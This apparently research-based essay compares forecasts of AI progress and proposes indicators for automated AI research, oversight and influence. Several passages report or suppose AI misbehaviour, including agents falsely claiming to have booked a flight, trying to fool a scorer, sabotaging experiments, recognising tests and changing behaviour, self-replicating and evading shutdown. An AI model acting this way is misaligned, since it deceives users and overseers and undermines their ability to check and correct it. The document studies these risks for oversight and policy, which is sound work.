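RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that people are catching fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an official catches them all, for an override rate of 2%. The rate falls to 1% if the system improves to ten mistakes and the official still catches them all, or if it still makes 20 and the official catches only half. Someone would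 have to independently check the recommendations the official approved to know which had happened.

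## Where the forecasts agree and where they differ

In July 2025, researchers who disagree about how fast AI will change the world spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and didn't find one. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published their shared views in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. Most of the agreement covers the period before "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. A year later, part of that agreement no longer holds.

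### What they agreed on and what they disputed

Both teams expected AI to spread gradually and to work mostly as a tool until strong AGI arrives. They expected that if AI automated one part of AI research, another part would slow down the rest, so progress would speed up, "but not dramatically so". They thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most work early that year.

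They considered it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London instead, whereas an AI system might get lost on the website and then claim to have made the booking.

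They also agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it would not be proved wrong if someone gave AI that control. The *AI 2027* team added that handing important decisions to an AI might make sense one day, after rigorous evidence that the AI is safe.

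The forecasters disagreed about later years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The two groups also disagreed about how much benchmark scores exaggerate usefulness and whether strong AGI could emerge from a laboratory.

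### How the shared expectations fared in 2026

Benchmark results have improved quickly, as the essay expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest time horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the essay covered a much wider set of benchmarks and allowed until 2027 or 2028.

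The expectation about simple tasks is weak and still unresolved. The two teams said only that they wouldn't be surprised if agents failed at them, so an AI agent that reliably made bookings wouldn't contradict them.

They had also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. If the proof holds, it is an extraordinary result, but it doesn't settle whether AI can make discoveries alone, because a person took part.

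The expectation that AI wouldn't dramatically accelerate AI research now looks the most doubtful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November study of Anthropic found the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR also estimates that progress more broadly has roughly doubled in speed, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is possible, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

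Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. By that definition, the shared expectation has failed or is about to fail, at least at one company and for tasks that are easy to measure.

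The study also changed the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model in August, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

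Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The joint essay said that strong AGI, which it defined in a similar way, probably would not arrive before 2029. The two teams no longer share that forecast, though the revision doesn't show that it was wrong.

### Whether AI has to learn slowly from the real world

Narayanan's 2025 conversation with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, started from his claim that agents must learn slowly, inside real organisations. Cotra suggested that skills might transfer from areas where AI systems can practise easily. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. A company that could collect 1,000 such examples a day would need ten days instead of 27 years.

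Scott Alexander and his colleagues make a related argument in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Self-driving cars have taken two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Alexander and his colleagues conclude that the obstacle is that today's AI learns too little from each example, and they see no reason why this should stay below the human level. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent many years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But if teenagers learn to drive quickly because of that earlier experience, the comparison supports Cotra's point about transfer.

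Narayanan also distinguishes between tasks by how serious a mistake would be. A research assistant that produces a flawed report wastes some time, while a shopping agent that makes a similar mistake spends the user's money. Cotra thinks one or two missing abilities, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors, might explain most of this unreliability. If so, agents could quickly become more reliable at many tasks at once. If instead each task has its own unusual cases, companies will have to fix them one task at a time.

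In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This favours Narayanan's view, but a few months of slow growth at one company can't rule out the sudden improvement Cotra has in mind.

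### Whether automated research overcomes the other bottlenecks

Alexander and his colleagues think the boldest users set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious. Their thesis requires only that AI laboratories, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly. They think a superintelligent system could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those obstacles would remain however much AI's design improved.

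In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their framework even to AI that improves itself. Narayanan has since made his position more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Responding to Anthropic's figures on automated research, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole research process, and that automating the process wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to define as a task. He adds that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that researchers' ideas could become more alike if they use similar AI models.

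METR's study weakens the first part of this argument, since it found faster progress and no sign of bottlenecks that would soon prevent more. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee and published in Hyperdimensional, quotes critics who object that the study's redactions make the result hard to check, or that spending on computing power has grown even faster than capabilities. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. The study doesn't show what would happen in hospitals or factories, where Narayanan expects most of the delay.

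### Whether firms keep paying for oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The *AI 2027* team agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. The team also doubts that companies will be careful, citing Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it offline briefly, and millions of people soon went back to asking it factual questions.

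Narayanan's optimism depends on companies keeping enough points at which people can intervene, and on adequate spending to help those people understand the AI. As agents get faster, these points take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of them for human review. If agents do everything else three times as fast, the project takes 40 days, and skipping the review saves a quarter of that. If they do it 30 times as fast, the project takes 13 days, and skipping the review saves more than three quarters. A company racing its competitors therefore has much more to gain by dropping the review when agents are faster.

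A firm might keep paying for human review if it regularly catches expensive mistakes, or if the law requires it. Narayanan now considers AI development with no human involvement a better target for regulation than computing power. This brings his position closer to that of the *AI 2027* team, although the team wants a broader slowdown.

### Whether people notice errors in time

Narayanan thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defences that don't rely on preventing this. He expects weak models to cause small problems first, which would let people improve those defences gradually. If the first model to spread were already very powerful, people would have had no practice defending against weaker ones.

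Cotra worries that the small problems may not come first. AI companies could use their best systems mainly for research and release few products, so outsiders would meet very capable AI with little warning. Defenders might also be unable to rely on their own AI if it cooperated with the attackers' AI. Narayanan replied that a lack of warning would most likely mean people hadn't measured the right things. He also argued that it would be very hard to justify any policy without gradual warnings, though this doesn't show that the warnings will come.

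The Hugging Face breach gives each of them some support. It was a limited version of the problem, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, as Narayanan would hope. But the early warning signs never reached the people who could have stopped the tests, so a visible error isn't always stopped in time.

### The expert panel between the two positions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In its survey of April and May 2026, experts gave AI on average a 35% chance of being about as important as electricity by 2040, which is the comparison *AI as Normal Technology* makes. They gave it another 35% chance of being more important, comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans.

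The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The main definition of AGI requires AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, based on top human performance at the vast majority of such tasks, so it is unclear which definition the dates refer to.

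The 2050 date is also easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the median answers gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians for different questions may not match any one person's answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so the median is not a consensus.

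The panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks. Its median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but the longest had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

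Earlier forecasters, who were different people from the current panel, did worse. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI did so in July 2025. The current experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the reported proof stands, this happened about 14 years before the deadline.

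These misses are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. AGI as the panel defines it also has to handle work that no benchmark covers, and the panel's forecasts for that work are largely untested.

### The forecasts side by side

"Silent" means that a forecast makes no clear prediction on the point.

| Forecast | Productivity | Replication | Human influence | Oversight | Expected timing |
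|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Explosive progress in AI research, then the wider economy | Companies run the copies themselves | Lost in the race ending, kept in the slowdown ending | Fails as agents outpace their supervisors, unless the company slows down | Superintelligence in December 2027 in the scenario |
| AI as Normal Technology | Gradual rise, as with electricity | People should assume it is possible | People stay in charge while relying heavily on AI | Becomes a larger part of human work | Decades |
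| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.66% in total | Silent | Silent | Silent | Ten years |
| Explosive-growth models | Up to tens of per cent a year | Silent | Silent | Silent | Once AI can do nearly all work |
| Expert panel | Silent on growth, but AI may matter as much as electricity or more | Silent | Silent on power, but 58% of experts expect people to make difficult decisions better | Silent | AGI in 2050, if before 2100 |
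| Rogue replication | Silent | Agents fund and copy themselves | Silent on human institutions | Fails because there is no central off switch | Late 2026 in one scenario, which now looks too early |
| Gradual disempowerment | Can keep rising | Not needed | Lost through voluntary delegation | People can no longer judge the work or take it back | No fixed date |

Many of these forecasts can be true together because they cover different things. The small gain Acemoglu forecasts is consistent with slow adoption, and neither rules out rapid progress inside a few laboratories. Anthropic may already be improving its models twice as fast while only about a fifth of American firms use any AI. Rogue replication could happen with fast or slow economic growth, because it depends on capable models escaping control and on weak defences.

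Gradual disempowerment is also compatible with much of *AI as Normal Technology*. Cotra described a world in which human chief executives have to let AI make all their decisions because every competitor does the same. Narayanan said "we're definitely headed for that world" but compared it to companies' dependence on the internet, and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. Kulveit and colleagues would see this as a loss of human influence. They disagree mainly about whether people could still take decisions back, and less about whether firms will defer to AI.

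Other pairs of forecasts conflict. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 that quickly leads to superintelligence would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will still do some jobs better than AI for 50 years. Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity gain and explosive growth can't both happen in the same decade, though one could follow the other. The panel's roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is hard to reconcile with a 35% to 65% chance of something similar before 2028, even allowing for the different definitions.

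Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who try to combine their view with *AI 2027* may contradict themselves. But they also say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. For example, a reader could expect agents to spread slowly through most firms and still doubt that AI companies will keep control of the agents they use themselves.

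## Indicators proposed for telling the forecasts apart

An indicator helps to choose between two forecasts only if it is more likely under one than the other. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster considers a fast and a slow trajectory equally likely, and an observation has a 60% chance of occurring on the fast one and a 20% chance on the slow one. The observation would raise the probability of the fast trajectory from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. An observation with chances of 95% and 90% would raise it to only 51%. Higher benchmark scores are usually weak evidence because the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor both expected them.

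The absence of an expected observation is also evidence. If the observation with chances of 95% and 90% failed to appear, the probability of the fast trajectory would fall to 33%, but there is only a 7.5% chance of that. To compare indicators before the results are in, a forecaster can weight each possible change by its chance. From even odds, if p and q are an observation's probabilities on the two trajectories, the expected change is

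|p − q| / 2

This is 20 percentage points for the observation with chances of 60% and 20%, but 2.5 points for the one with chances of 95% and 90%.

Counting overlapping indicators as independent overstates the evidence. Two independent observations, each with a 60% chance under one forecast and a 20% chance under another, would raise the first forecast's probability from 50% to 90%. If the two observations always occurred together, seeing both would raise it only to 75%. METR's time horizon and most coding benchmarks overlap heavily because both rise when models get better at self-contained software tasks.

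### Questions that might change minds

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It published the findings in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change either side's view. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

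In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how the group looked for cruxes among questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The researchers scored questions by value of information, which is how far the answer would shift one person's forecast on average, and by value of discrimination, which is how far it would change the gap between two people's forecasts. Both scores account for how likely each answer is, so a question about an alarming but very improbable event scores low.

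The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would have become more worried after a real demonstration, while years of progress without one would have made the concerned group less worried. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

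The discussion changed the forecasts little. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

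Good cruxes are rare partly because a question can bring two people's forecasts closer, on average, only if they disagree about the likely answer. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and gives a test result a 60% chance. Her estimate would rise to 35% with the result and fall to 10% without it. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives the result a 10% chance. His estimate would rise to 5.5% with the result and fall to 0.5% without it. The gap between them is now 24 points, and it would be 29.5 points with the result or 9.5 without it. She therefore expects an average gap of 21.5 points, and he expects 11.5. If they had agreed on the chance of the result, neither could have expected the gap to shrink.

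The two groups expected similar answers to many questions about AI capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. Near-term economic effects weren't strong cruxes either. The groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about aligning AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

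Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other, and asked them about a distant catastrophe. Indicators may work better for questions about the nearer future, such as whether agents will automate AI research by 2028. The replication question is still open, and METR has given it a lower priority. If by 2030 nobody has found the full capability to replicate, that will be reassuring only if someone has kept looking for it.

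### Why the same data can support both sides

The July 2025 workshop that led to the two teams' joint essay, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also produced a list of indicators. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *When AI Builds AI*. Larsen of the *AI 2027* team was a co-author, and Kapoor of the other team took part in the discussions.

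Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute about automated AI research. When they wrote, AI agents struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that agents would soon catch up. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that progress is about to accelerate, or that AI is finishing the easy tasks and will soon run out of them. Both sides consider each of these observations about equally likely, so neither side changes its forecast.

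Their report sets out four models of what could happen as AI does more of the research. The observations in the last column are inferences from those models.

| Model | What happens | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress helps AI take over the remaining work | Progress keeps accelerating while people's share of the work shrinks towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the research, but further improvements need too much computing power or other inputs | Automation keeps rising while progress slows |
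| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the rest limit the whole | The same human tasks take up a growing share of each project |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | New human tasks appear as AI takes over old ones |

METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and it sees no sign of a bottleneck soon. This is evidence against progress already being tightly limited, but it doesn't rule out a later fizzle, because both an explosion and a fizzle begin with faster progress. The kinds of work human researchers do a year from now may be more informative than another estimate of speed.

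Results are harder to explain away if forecasters record their probabilities in advance. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which Cotra favours this approach. She considers the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel promising because its members make detailed predictions, explain their reasoning and can later see who was right.

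### Signs of automated AI research

Benchmarks can show that AI is able to do research before companies rely on it. Toner and colleagues sort the relevant skills into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and setting a research strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, which matter most for full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from one level to the next. P-Zero Research's later test of research taste only begins to cover the top two levels.

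They rate three indicators as both valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of technical progress in AI, and researchers' own impressions. They consider three others valuable but harder to collect: performance on messy tasks, the ability to learn new skills during use, and the size and sophistication of the jobs companies delegate to AI. METR's time horizon covers task length, but none of the three harder indicators has a comparable public measure.

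In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman, one of the workshop's organisers, had already listed signs that the public could see. He described the slowest and fastest scenarios he found believable. Even the fast one didn't produce AGI, which he defined as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026, so readers can now compare the list with events.

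The most easily measured signs fit the fast scenario. Agents can complete much longer tasks than before, and spending on data centres is still growing rapidly. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Other signs are harder to measure. Newman looked for agents that could plan a marketing campaign from a company's scattered documents, resist attempts to trick them, and learn continuously, as a salesperson improves over 500 pitches. He also expected at least one fundamentally new technique a year.

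Newman considered slow adoption ambiguous evidence about the pace of technical progress. Regulation and established interests could delay adoption while AI research continued at full speed, but resistance to AI because it was inflexible would suggest that the technology was limited. The 22% adoption rate among American firms therefore helps little in predicting when AGI will arrive, though it matters a great deal to a forecast of productivity.

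He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, and doubted that outsiders would be able to tell. In Newman's slow scenario, AI still doubles the speed at which researchers work, so a reported doubling could fit either scenario. Only a much larger or still-growing effect would favour the fast one.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance that would make governments reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI autonomously completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress.

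Both thresholds need interpretation. METR found that agents could complete some projects lasting days or weeks, which may meet the first threshold, depending on what counts as an ordinary software project. On the second, Claude led 26% of research at Anthropic in August. If that share keeps rising at its recent rate of about four percentage points a month, it will pass 50% in early 2027. But "leading" research under human supervision isn't necessarily the same as substantially automating it. A government that automatically tied an expensive measure to either threshold could act only because a definition had changed, or fail to act because a company defined the term narrowly. It would be safer for the threshold to trigger a review by a fixed date.

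Sarma and colleagues also argue that different decisions call for different evidence. Safety measures should be based on what AI can do and whether that changes an existing risk, for example by giving hackers an advantage over defenders. Retraining programmes can wait for observed effects on jobs. Waiting is much riskier with replication than with employment, because copies of an agent could spread before they showed up in ordinary statistics.

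Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies usually announce scores only when they release a model. She also thinks code statistics should cover review as well as writing. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but people might still have checked every line. Cotra would measure the share of pull requests that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Separate percentages for writing and review aren't enough to calculate this share. If AI wrote 80% of the changes and reviewed 50%, it could have done both for anywhere between 30% and 50% of them.

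### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering automation, AI progress and oversight. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. It distinguishes both from the company's capacity for oversight, because a company with enough skilled staff and good monitoring tools may still skip checks to save time.

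Automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored continuously in ways that people would not accept for themselves, and may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But they also produce more work to check and can erode reviewers' skills.

Chan and colleagues would measure the gap most directly by having companies record what kind of review each piece of AI-generated work received, which defects it had and when someone found them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%. If, hypothetically, serious defects reached users in 2% of the changes people review and 6% of those they don't, that shift would raise the overall rate from 2.4% to 3.3%, even if the AI's code got no worse. Because the company also handled 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number of serious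 defects would more than quadruple. Separating defects by level of review would show how much of the change came from weaker checking.

Chan and colleagues propose counting the times AI systems try to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test, but this count can mislead when monitoring improves. If monitors catch a quarter of 20 attempts one year and three quarters of 12 attempts the next, the recorded number rises from five to nine although the real number has fallen. Another of their metrics could help correct for this. Researchers would instruct an agent to attempt sabotage in a controlled copy of the company's systems and measure how often the monitors noticed. Dividing five by 25% and nine by 75% recovers the true totals, provided that real attempts are no harder to detect than staged ones, which is doubtful if an agent is trying to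 avoid detection.

They also suggest comparing AI alone with teams of people and AI on the same research tasks. If the teams do better and their human members mainly supervise, human oversight is still improving the work. If AI does just as well alone, a company has less reason to pay for supervision. This comparison could separate the forecasts well, because human researchers add little by late 2027 in *AI 2027*, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep adding value for decades. The result would depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks, so one trial wouldn't be enough.

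Some of the metrics are easier to collect. A list of the actions that agents may take without approval would reveal changes in autonomy that no capability test can detect, such as Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default in Claude Code. Companies could also record how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI's work, though hours may understate the effort of checking, which may take less time but more concentration. Asking the people who approve a training run or product launch how much they relied on AI would provide evidence about both influence and oversight. But staff might understate their reliance, and Chan and colleagues consider the answers highly sensitive because they would reveal company strategy.

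### Latest readings

| Indicator | What rival forecasts expect | Latest reading | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Productivity** | | | | |
| US total factor productivity | Acemoglu: AI adds under 0.07 points a year. Explosive-growth models: output eventually grows by up to tens of per cent a year | 0.8% growth in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, public | Arrives late, and ordinary swings hide small effects |
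| Software releases compared with code written | Slow adoption: releases lag far behind code. Fast automation: the gap closes | 1.3 times the releases for 17.3 times the lines of code, according to Demirer and colleagues | GitHub and software firms | Doesn't show whether anyone uses the software |
| Speed of AI progress inside AI companies | *AI 2027*: keeps accelerating. *AI as Normal Technology*: other limits slow it | Roughly doubled at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to METR | AI companies | Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence |
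| **Replication** | | | | |
| Tests of the whole process, including earning money and avoiding removal | Rogue replication: agents complete it. Doubters: money or defences stop them | No complete test. Opus 4.6 installed another model in 81% of runs that it didn't refuse | Research groups and AI companies | Researchers choose easy targets and tell the agents to copy themselves |
| Agents running outside anyone's control | Rogue replication: numbers grow quickly. Doubters: defenders remove isolated cases | No fully autonomous replicators in October 2026, according to Anthropic | Cloud companies, internet providers and security firms | Hidden copies go uncounted |
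| **Influence** | | | | |
| Official decisions that follow AI advice without an independent check | Gradual disempowerment: the share rises and people can't reverse it. *AI as Normal Technology*: people can still overrule AI | None | Government bodies | Good advice and careless approval can look the same |
| Purchases that agents choose under general permission | Gradual disempowerment: a growing share of spending. *AI as Normal Technology*: people keep setting limits | No separate figure. Alipay's AI service handled over 120 million transactions in a week | Payment companies | Includes purchases that people may have chosen themselves |
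| **Oversight** | | | | |
| Pull requests without human review | *AI 2027*: people can't keep up. *AI as Normal Technology*: people spend more of their time on control | Rose from 11% to 32% at one company | Software firms | A quick glance counts as a review |
| Dangerous commands that people refuse | *AI 2027*: supervisors miss more. *AI as Normal Technology*: better tools and training help | 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment | AI companies | The testers' own work wasn't at risk |
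| Time until a developer stops unauthorised activity | *AI 2027*: lengthens as agents get better at hiding. *AI as Normal Technology*: shortens as firms learn | Eight days after the July 2026 break-in, and the same day in September, at OpenAI | AI companies | Misses activity that nobody has discovered |

Few of these readings strongly favor one forecast over another. The productivity figures are evidence that AI was not yet transforming the whole economy in 2025, but neither *AI 2027* nor the explosive-growth models requires that it was. The faster progress at Anthropic is more informative, because it counts against the view that other bottlenecks would prevent any large acceleration. The readings on oversight are mixed, and each comes from a single company, so they don't establish a trend.

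### Saturation, delay, disclosure and gaming

A test stops being informative once every leading model does well on it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. METR's time horizon has the same problem, and longer tasks are expensive to add. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its first trial, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $24,000. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $3.6 million. Keeping questions secret or replacing them often helps prevent models from learning the answers in training, but replacing them makes scores harder to compare over time.

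Other measures arrive too late to give warning. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual assessments. Employment figures could lag even further because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a company might sideline its researchers before it changes whom it hires or dismisses. Late measures are still useful for checking whether an early warning was right, but a lack of change in them is not evidence that nothing is happening.

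AI companies hold much of the most useful data and decide what to measure. They may publish results that attract investors or recruits while withholding worse ones. A company would announce an impressive result on either trajectory, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. A fixed publication schedule would make missing figures noticeable. Toner and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice and California's transparency law did little to reveal how far companies had automated AI research. They also warn that strict disclosure rules could backfire if company lawyers restricted information that staff had previously shared with officials informally.

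Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Cotra doubts that totals would hide each company's figures, because there are so few companies. If the average for four companies rises by ten points and three are known to have barely changed, the fourth must have risen by about 40. She also prefers public data to confidential reports because researchers are still working out what the indicators mean, and a small government agency might interpret them too slowly. A compromise would be to publish basic figures and show the rest to independent auditors, though readers would then have to trust the auditors, as they already do with METR's study of Anthropic.

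People can also change a number without changing what it is supposed to measure. If regulators limited the share of code that AI both writes and reviews, a company could have an employee click "approve" on each change. If executives rewarded teams for reporting few incidents, staff might look less hard for them. AI systems can distort results too. Models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them and adjust their behaviour, and the agents behind the Hugging Face breach were trying to fool a scorer. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than a low rate in real work, especially for more capable models.

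Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also became more common. Combining measures makes them harder to game, because a company that manipulated one figure would need to make it consistent with audits, staff surveys and defect records.

### Effects that still lack a usable measure

Productivity has the best public data, but researchers can't yet use it to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Researchers can measure oversight inside a single company, but no company publishes a regular series showing both how much checking its agents need and how much they get. Controlled tests measure individual abilities relevant to replication, but nobody has an equally good way to count copies outside those tests, and a count of zero could mean that there are none or that they are well hidden.

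There is no usable measure of AI's influence over companies or governments. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. No existing data series would show which group was closer in, say, 2035, because AI use could rise steadily in both cases.

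Organisations could test whether people can still take decisions back from AI agents. A benefits office could switch off its agents for one day each year, without warning, and record how many claims its staff decided correctly. If the staff's results got worse every year while the office's usual performance figures improved, the office would be losing the ability to work without AI. A test like this would cover only one office, and some claimants might wait longer for a decision that day. It would also miss agenda control, because no backlog appears when an AI system leaves out an option.
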